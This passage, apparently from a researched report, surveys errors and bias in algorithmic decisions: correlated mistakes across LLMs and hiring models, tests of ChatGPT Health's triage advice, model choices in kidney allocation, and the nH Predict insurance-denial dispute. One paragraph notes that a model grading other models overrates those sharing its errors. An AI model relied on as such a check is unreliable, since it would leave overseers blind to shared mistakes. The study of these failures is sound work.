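Shuffling that employer's list would turn the systematic error into a random one. Each comparison would be just as unreliable, but no group of surnames would gain over many rounds. Biases can also happen to offset each other. If a program pays 10 dollars too much on dental claims and 10 dollars too little on an equal number of eye claims, the insurer's total is right, though patients with eye problems are still underpaid. Some biases are too small to matter. At 1 dollar per claim, the insurer's bias comes to 100,000 dollars a year, well below the 320,000 dollars of ordinary noise.

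Correcting a bias quickly also limits the damage, but small biases take longer to detect. Suppose that auditors can establish the right payment for every claim, and that they recognise a bias once the average error is twice its standard error (the uncertainty that noise leaves in the average). They then need about 4 × (*s*/*b*)² claims, where *s* is the standard deviation of the errors on individual claims and *b* is the bias. If *s* is 1,000 dollars, they would find a bias of 100 dollars after 400 claims, when it had cost 40,000 dollars. A bias of 10 dollars would take 40,000 claims to find and would by then have cost 400,000 dollars, ten times as much.

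### What "narrow" means when cases are rare but grave

The few cases that a difference affects may account for much of the harm, and the standard deviation can hide this. An error of 100,000 dollars on one claim in 10,000 has practically the same standard deviation as an error of 1,000 dollars, up or down, on every claim (*s* = 1,000 in the variance formula). But the larger error can ruin a family, and the smaller one probably won't.

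The worked example of 100,000 benefit applicants counted every wrong refusal equally. Suppose that 100 of an insurer's 100,000 claims are for life-saving treatment and the rest are ordinary. Human reviewers decide 5% of all claims wrongly, including 5 of the 100 for life-saving treatment. A program wrongly decides 4% of the ordinary claims and 50 of the 100 for life-saving treatment. It makes 4,046 mistakes in total, against 5,000 for the reviewers. It makes 999 fewer mistakes on ordinary claims and 45 more on claims for life-saving treatment, so it does more harm overall if a mistake about life-saving treatment is more than about 22 times as bad as an ordinary one. Few people would put the ratio that low when comparing a refused transplant with a late payment for spectacles.

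The insurer could easily overlook the change. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain one of the grave claims on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

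## What happens when many institutions use similar models

Errors at different institutions can share a cause, as can errors in one insurer's decisions. Someone wrongly refused by one institution can often apply to another. If three institutions each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and err independently, all three will wrongly refuse only one applicant in 1,000. If they run the same program on the same facts, all three will wrongly refuse one in ten. Researchers use the term "monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, for a situation in which many institutions rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. Most research on monocultures concerns hiring.

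### Better rankings, worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can harm the institutions themselves. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm from a shared supplier. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

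Suppose there are three candidates, two of them suitable. An evaluator puts a suitable candidate first 80% of the time and the algorithm does so 90% of the time. Either suitable candidate is equally likely to come first, and the order of the other two candidates is random. The firms' chances of hiring a suitable person are then:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Expected suitable hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use evaluators | 74% | 74% | 1.48 |
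| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 82% | 72% | 1.54 |
| Both use the algorithm | 72.5% | 72.5% | 1.45 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. But once both have adopted it, both do worse than they did with evaluators. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. The first firm has already hired the top candidate on the list, so the second firm has to take the next one, and finds a suitable person only 55% of the time. With two independent evaluators, the second firm's own first choice is often still available, and it finds a suitable person 68% of the time.

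Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof has the same structure. They start with an algorithm that is as accurate as the evaluators. The firm that hires second then prefers an independent ranking, provided that when two such rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on each ranking is better on average than the second candidate on that ranking. Next they raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or an evaluator. At that point, both firms would do better if they both used evaluators than if they both used the algorithm, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind. This is still true if the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, but each firm's best choice is then to adopt it.

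The effect does not always occur, and it is usually small when it does. In the example above, it occurs only if the algorithm's success rate is between about 89% and 96%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another, with three firms, the value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in a closely related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad".

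### Rejection by everyone

For applicants, the main worry is systemic exclusion, the rejection of the same person by every institution that could have accepted them. Some of this would happen by chance. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore proposed a measure of "outcome homogenization" that divides the actual rate by the rate that independent decisions would produce:

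$$H = \frac{\text{share of people who fail everywhere}}{\text{product of the separate failure rates}}$$

If three employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, all three will reject the same applicant 6.4% of the time. If all three actually reject 16% of applicants, *H*, the observed rate divided by the expected rate, is 2.5.

Bommasani and colleagues expected models with shared components to fail the same people. They trained some groups of models on the same records and others on separate samples from the same source. Sharing records generally raised *H*, their measure of homogenization, but average error rates stayed nearly identical, so an accuracy check would have missed the difference. Homogenization was much clearer when measured for individuals than for racial groups.

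The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In one experiment, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained only on those photographs had more homogeneous failures than models adapted from CLIP, a shared foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. For both these photographs and text, adding a small classifier to an unchanged foundation model produced more homogeneous failures than retraining the whole model.

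*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from a system in use. It draws on records of 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through short computer games. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. Even different models often used the same game results for a person, because pymetrics stored the results and reused them for any application within 330 days.

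Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if decisions had been independent at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than chance would predict. In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people don't apply for every kind of job. If applicants kept to positions connected with those they had actually applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

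Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the algorithms. The experimenters made the applications about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about them, whereas real applicants differ in ability.

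### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

An institution that chooses a different LLM from its competitors may not avoid these problems, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a leaderboard of models' test results run by Stanford, when both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options, and the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

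Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even after allowing for these similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. When a model graded others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an error as correct whenever it would have made the same one.

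Kim and colleagues then asked 20 LLMs to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In each simulated market, every firm had the same vacancy and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When the firms used different LLMs, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model with one fixed ranking, 75% would get none.

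The 0.3% figure assumes that firms ignore the applications and choose at random. Twenty infallible recruiters filling the same vacancy would all interview the same quarter of applicants, leaving 75% with no interview. Some of the gap between 0.3% and 20% must therefore come from models selecting the same applicants on merit, and Kim and colleagues accept that some applicants may be a poor fit.

The researchers also tried to isolate error by rating 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves and comparing how the models' ratings differed from their own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. This is better evidence of shared error, but it is not conclusive, because if the human rating of a résumé is too low, every model that rates it correctly will appear to err in the same direction.

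Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) separated merit from bias more directly in *Monocultural Biases*. They gave ten models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which to call for an interview. One candidate in each pair appeared in eight versions, with the same qualifications but names and graduation dates that suggested a different race, sex or age. The researchers tested each model before and after post-training (chatbot tuning).

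Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills suited the job. It also made their decisions more alike, and systemic exclusion rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Part of that rise probably reflects agreement about merit. But the post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the originals to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. Exclusion rates after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Since the qualifications were the same for every group, differences in merit can't explain that range.

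### When the number of places is fixed

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that a firm that can't get its first choice will hire someone else. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate ends up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, though a shared algorithm may change which one.

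Applicants may even gain on average. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms and applicants and found that more applicants get their first choice of employer when all firms use the same algorithm. The applicants it ranks highly receive several offers and can take the one they like best. The firms do less well, because independent rankings would together have identified better applicants.

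Kim and colleagues found the same benefit for applicants in a second simulation, where 30 firms each hired one of 60 people. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same LLM, although this measure leaves out the 30 people without a job. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job if all firms used one LLM, and about seven times as likely if firms chose at random. Firms did best with the latest model from each company. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

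The benefits may not reach everyone equally. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) found that inequality can increase if institutions' rankings agree more closely about one group of applicants than about another.

The argument also depends on the number of places being fixed. A shortage of organs limits the number of transplants, but no similar shortage limits how many claims insurers approve. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every institution admits anyone above a set score, more people will get in when the institutions use different algorithms. Their argument therefore works much better for jobs and transplants than for insurance claims.

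### How much agreement is too much?

Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If all questions are equally hard, independent models should both be right or both be wrong on 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead half the questions are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 30%, each model still scores 60% overall. But the expected agreement rises to 70%, even if the models' errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty.

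Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data used by Kim and colleagues. They allowed for difficulty in this way, and for some wrong answers being more likely to be chosen than others. The correlations between models on Helm shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

But this correction can hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model looks like a hard question. They demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a type of model, trained to predict people's incomes. The 40 seemed uncorrelated when analysed on their own, but their correlation became visible when the analysis included other types of model, which erred on different people. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

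No conclusion was reached about Helm. On Hugging Face, some correlation remained, and the models clustered more by developer and family than by subject specialisation. The 60% figure is therefore a sound count of shared wrong answers, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement a more varied set of suppliers would remove. For people at risk of a wrong refusal, a better test of difficulty is whether competent humans also find the case hard. On the grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, models' failures resembled one another's more than they resembled people's, which suggests that what is hard for models differs from what is hard for humans.

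### Training models to fail separately

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) asks whether a developer with only one set of records can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. Many training methods involve random choices, so training again on the same records can produce a different model. If a person's wrong result came from those random choices, training more models will probably help.

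Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods whose prediction about a person rarely changes when the random choices stay the same and only the sample of records differs. Let *q* be the chance that one run errs about a person, and *ρ* the chance that the prediction changes between two samples. If *q* is below one half, the chance that *k* runs on the same records all err is at most

$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

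for all but a fraction √*ρ* of possible samples. If *q* is 10% and *ρ* is 1%, five runs all err at most 0.24% of the time, for at least nine samples in ten. Methods this stable need a great deal of data, however, and Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to train each model on a separate part of the records.

Neither approach helps if the training data lacks the necessary information. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and every model trained on the sample may then reject the group's members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid the need for some increase of this kind in the number of records.

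### Shared suppliers in the five fields

Many employers are known to get hiring software from the same suppliers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms in May 2023. These figures don't measure how widely triage or stock-ordering software is shared. Several insurers have also used the same tool to predict how long patients need to stay in care.

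The argument that a monoculture exists in decisions about medical urgency, stock orders, foreign policy and legislation is partly an inference from tests of LLMs. Kim and colleagues did not test whether models that choose the same wrong answers in examinations also make the same mistakes about patients, orders, crises or statutes, so this is an assumption. The inference is weaker still for predictive scoring models that an institution fits to its own records.

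Institutions that use the same supplier do not always use the same model. Only 42 of pymetrics's models served more than one employer, and institutions that share an LLM may give it different instructions. But institutions that buy from different suppliers may be less independent of each other than they appear. To find out how far two hospitals share their errors, someone would have to run the same patients' records through both systems and compare the results with what happened to those patients.

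## Unstated priorities in medical triage and transplant decisions

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. A program can estimate a patient's risk accurately and still give bad triage advice, because the advice also depends on how the program weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip to hospital. An LLM makes this trade-off even without instructions on how to make it.

One example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026 to give health guidance directly to the public. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it.

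### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the service two days after its launch and published the results in Nature Medicine in February. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care. This gave 960 responses. Three physicians, all authors of the paper, used clinical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The results for the other half were:

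| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. But over all 480 responses in the table, its advice was too urgent 25% of the time and not urgent enough 9% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the average direction of its errors would have concluded that it was too cautious.

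The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, covering two illnesses. According to the supplement to the Nature Medicine paper, the tool under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. If the 64 responses were independent, the 52% figure would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But errors tend to cluster by illness. Treating the two illnesses as a random sample of emergencies gives a standard error of about 36 points, so the figure is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

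Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and the tool sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses. Adding these lowers the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). That figure isn't representative either, because the researchers chose these four as textbook emergencies. The test is good evidence that the tool handled this asthma attack badly, but weak evidence of how often the tool misses emergencies.

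The tool's explanations suggest that a lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain its errors. In the asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of respiratory failure, but advised waiting because he could still speak in full sentences. In some ketoacidosis responses, it named the condition but called it early or mild. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version of the case that included test results. An LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the relevant facts were at least available to it.

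Test results also affected a safety feature. When a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, without test results, the tool displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the message included normal test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the link appeared in none of the 16 responses.

### OpenAI's reply and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today, a news site for health professionals, that the company welcomed independent research but the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson also said OpenAI continuously updates the model.

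*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) develops the first objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt required the tool to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. In an ordinary conversation, it could have asked how the patient's breathing was changing, or advised going to hospital if it got worse. The paper also describes work by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who found that open models' internal features for medical content were active while the models read a case but inactive when the models chose a letter.

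Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that their format excluded hedged advice. They argue that real users would probably get worse results, because users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. The format can't fully explain the tool's errors, since the tool answered all 128 textbook emergencies correctly in the same format. But the format may matter more when the urgency depends on how an illness develops.

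The January version of the service is no longer publicly available, so no one can repeat the test on it. Newer general-purpose models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The products and cases differ from those in the earlier test, so the lower rates don't show that OpenAI has corrected ChatGPT Health.

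All these tests used written cases rather than observed patients. They show what advice a person with particular symptoms might receive, but not whether anyone followed it or came to harm.

### From a probability to a decision

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the vignettes in July to test whether the missed emergencies came from poor estimates of risk or from the weight given to each kind of mistake.

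If *R* is the cost ratio between a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral, a program should refer a patient whose probability *p* of needing emergency care is above the decision threshold introduced earlier:

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

With *R* at 1, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 17% when *R* is 5 and to 9% when *R* is 10.

A model does not come with a stated *R*, but its answers can reveal one. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. In a separate query, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. They then fitted a curve to find the probability at which the model switched from no to yes. If this threshold is *t*, the implied cost ratio is

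$$R = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

A model that refers patients when it estimates their risk at above 20% behaves as if *R* were 4. As a check, Yamin and colleagues measured the share of each model's decisions that followed from its own probabilities and a single threshold, and found it was generally between 80% and 100%.

The recovered ratio is reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to patients whose true risk is 10%, and refers everyone at or above that level. Its stated probabilities imply an *R* of 1.5, but it is actually referring patients at a true risk of 10%, which corresponds to an *R* of 9. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that the percentages did not match how often patients needed emergency care. Hospitals should therefore not treat the ratios as precise measures of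 a model's priorities.

Asking a model how confident it is does not solve this problem. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed.

### What the reanalysis found

Yamin and colleagues' main analysis covered 576 cases, including 64 asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of these emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Without any instructions about priorities, the other model families shown (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5) caught 94–100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%.

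The models ranked patients by risk better than the tool's advice would suggest. Given one random emergency and one random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency a higher probability 95–99% of the time. These models included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

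These results depend on the same two illnesses as the original 52%. Yamin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 640 emergency cases from 20 scenarios, including many for which the physicians had also accepted a visit within 24–48 hours. The models still ranked patients well, at 88–94%. Stating a high cost ratio again increased GPT-5-mini's referrals of these patients, by roughly 30%, and increased unnecessary referrals only marginally.

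Most of the capable models moved in the requested direction. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios with reasoning off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at extreme ratios. A hospital that states its priorities in a prompt would still have to check that the model follows them.

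Yamin and colleagues caution that a high threshold doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's failures. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, so it may not have applied one consistent cost ratio. A change in threshold also may not fully explain how the instructions affected GPT-5-mini. Lowering the threshold alone should normally produce more false alarms as well as catch more emergencies. With the instructions, GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies without extra false alarms, which suggests that they also made its decisions more consistent with its estimates.

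The second caveat is that the researchers could not reproduce the service, because OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), safeguards or exact configuration. They also could not get probabilities from the tool, so they inferred its priorities from its position on GPT-5-mini's curve. They recovered cost ratios from 18 model configurations without stated priorities, and all 18 gave moderate to strong weight to safety. The tool's apparent reluctance to refer people may therefore have come from OpenAI's instructions or the four-letter format rather than the underlying model.

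Three of the four authors, including Eric Horvitz, list Microsoft as an affiliation, and Khurram Yamin did the research during an internship there. Bryan Wilder is at Carnegie Mellon University. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that better instructions can correct much of the problem. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis.

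Even if a model follows its instructions perfectly, someone has to choose *R*, and a small set of vignettes can make a cautious setting seem to cause fewer unnecessary referrals than it would in practice. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 enquiries are emergencies. One program catches 48% of emergencies with 10% false alarms, and another catches 97% with 20%. The second program catches 490 more emergencies but sends 9,900 more people to hospital unnecessarily, about 20 for each extra emergency. It is better only if missing an emergency is more than about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. In the main set of vignettes, one case in nine was an emergency. At that rate, the second program would unnecessarily send fewer than two more people to hospital for each extra emergency it caught.

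### Who should get a kidney?

Deciding who gets a scarce treatment requires judging whose claim is stronger, as well as estimating each patient's risk. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices models and people made between two patients who both needed the only available kidney. In one experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

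Most models, like most people, gave priority to younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices matched people's less closely on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured patients with more dependents when the patients were otherwise alike, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking also differed.

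A second experiment, with 289 people, tested how the considerations ranked. People generally put age before drinking habits, but could still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other considerations. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A model can therefore match human judgement on each consideration separately and still make different choices when they conflict.

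The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In the first experiment, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while each model did so in between 0.2% and 6.2%. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" made little difference.

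This uniformity would matter over many decisions. Suppose 60% of doctors would give a kidney to one type of patient and 40% to another. If different doctors decide such cases, the second type receives about 40% of the kidneys, whereas a model that always follows the majority gives them none. Variation between doctors is noise and is unfair to individuals, but it works somewhat like a lottery, giving both types of patient a chance.

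Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% accuracy in predicting the same people's other choices, about the same as a simple decision tree. Fine-tuning also led the models to express indecision, but more than 60% of their undecided answers were for cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

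The study cannot show harm to transplant patients. Real allocation depends on medical compatibility, logistics and regulations, which the scenarios left out. The participants came mainly from Western, educated populations, and their majority opinion is not a standard of correctness. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also no longer current.

### Descriptions that should not matter

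Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, removed medical differences altogether. They asked an OpenAI model, gpt-5-chat-latest, to make 30,618 choices between two patients competing for resources such as an early specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme. The prompt stated that both had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. A model that ignored the other details would choose each patient half the time, but its estimated choices were:

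| Difference between the patients | Chance of choosing the first-named |
|---|---|
| Indigenous rather than white | 81% |
| Black rather than white | 66% |
| Woman rather than man | 57% |
| Aged 90 rather than 60 | 41% |
| Major donor rather than non-donor | 32% |
| Friend of a hospital leader rather than unconnected | 31% |
| High-status job rather than hourly or service work | 31% |

Wealth and connections can bring people preferential treatment in hospitals, so the model seems to have reversed a familiar bias. Some ethical theories would defend giving priority to disadvantaged patients, but the model did not follow such a theory consistently. It chose unemployed patients slightly less often than those in hourly or service work. The model had to choose one of two patients with equal claims and could neither draw lots nor refer the decision to a doctor, which Gandhi and Balas acknowledge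 probably amplified small preferences. It also chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. The audit covered one model on one day. It had no human comparison group, so it measures how far the model departed from neutrality rather than from what hospital staff would have decided.

Gandhi and Balas also describe a larger audit by Omar and colleagues (2025), *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models*. It covered more than 1.7 million outputs from nine LLMs and found differences between social groups in triage, testing and treatment that the patients' medical condition did not justify. Audits of this kind repeat the same medical case with different descriptions of the patient, so they have many more outputs than distinct cases, as the ChatGPT Health test did.

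Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data did not rule one out. The under-triage rate for Black patients could have been anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used emergency department records instead of invented cases. They created 12 versions of each record by changing only the patient's sex and race, making 2,280 cases. Some models' triage levels changed with the patient's sex, and the changes were larger in some racial groups than in others.

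Changing one description at a time is a strong way to show that the description affected the advice, but it does not show which version of the advice was medically right. Lee, Shang and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a patient's sex can sometimes be relevant to a diagnosis. The method also does not show how many patients would be worse off, since that depends on what information a hospital gives the model and whether staff follow its advice.

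### Comparison with physicians' triage

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the decisions of 25 physicians on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The physicians had assigned each patient one of five urgency levels on arrival. The models later read anonymised summaries of the same cases.

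The models' agreement with physicians was moderate at best. DeepSeek matched the physicians' level for 59% of patients and Grok for 34%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4's score as about 0.47 in the abstract but 0.40 in the detailed results.

On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had. But when the models predicted who needed a hospital bed, they differed from the physicians in different directions. Qwen identified about 79% of the patients physicians had admitted, but would also have admitted about 43% of those physicians had sent home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients. A hospital that replaced one model with another could go from admitting too many patients to admitting too few, at least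 by its physicians' standards.

The physicians could see the patient, while the models had only what someone had recorded, which did not always include vital signs. Some of the disagreement may also reflect local practice, because hospitals apply triage rules differently and staff learn many of these conventions on the job. In a separate test on hospital records, Lee, Shang and colleagues gave an LLM 40 similar past cases to imitate, and its agreement with the recorded triage levels (weighted kappa) rose from 0.56 to 0.65.

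The patients in Thessaloniki were real, but the comparison can't show whether the models would have harmed or helped them, because Nedos and colleagues did not follow up what happened to them. Without follow-up, they could not tell whether the model or the physician was wrong when the two disagreed. Follow-up would settle some of these cases. If a physician sent someone home whom a model would have admitted, and that person returned seriously ill the next day, the model was probably right. But if a physician admitted someone whom a model would have sent home, and the patient recovered, follow-up would not show who was right, because the treatment may have caused the recovery. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the records show only what happened after the physician's actual decision.

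## Insurance denials that are rarely appealed

A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for care may never learn of the mistake unless someone appeals. The patient may pay for the care privately or go without it, and the insurer's records will look the same as if the refusal had been right.

The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people.

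### From a request to a denial

Suppose an 85-year-old woman breaks her hip, and her doctor wants her to recover in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how naviHealth handles such a case. naviHealth first decides whether to authorise the stay, and later reviews whether the plan should keep paying for it. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care. If a coordinator can't determine that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these directors, who are physicians, can deny cover.

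nH Predict estimates how much function the patient will regain, how long she will stay and what help she will need afterwards. According to the plaintiffs' account in ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), it does this by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with 6 million patient records. Coordinators use the forecast to plan her discharge. It also helps them choose the date of her next review, although UnitedHealth says that they remain responsible for the schedule and that medical directors do not rely on the tool.

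Even on the company's account, the forecast can affect when a patient faces a review. If the tool underestimated how long one kind of patient needs, coordinators might review those patients earlier and more often. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending cover, four reviews would raise a patient's risk to about 19%. The forecast could raise the risk in this way even if the physician who denies cover never saw it, though this is a possible mechanism and not a finding about nH Predict.

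When cover is about to end, the facility gives the patient a notice. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, she receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to contest the denial before she sees the full reasons. If she goes home instead, her stay ends close to the forecast date even if the forecast was wrong, so the length of her stay doesn't reveal the error.

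### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and the estate of another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth overrode doctors' decisions with a model that it knew had "a 90% error rate".

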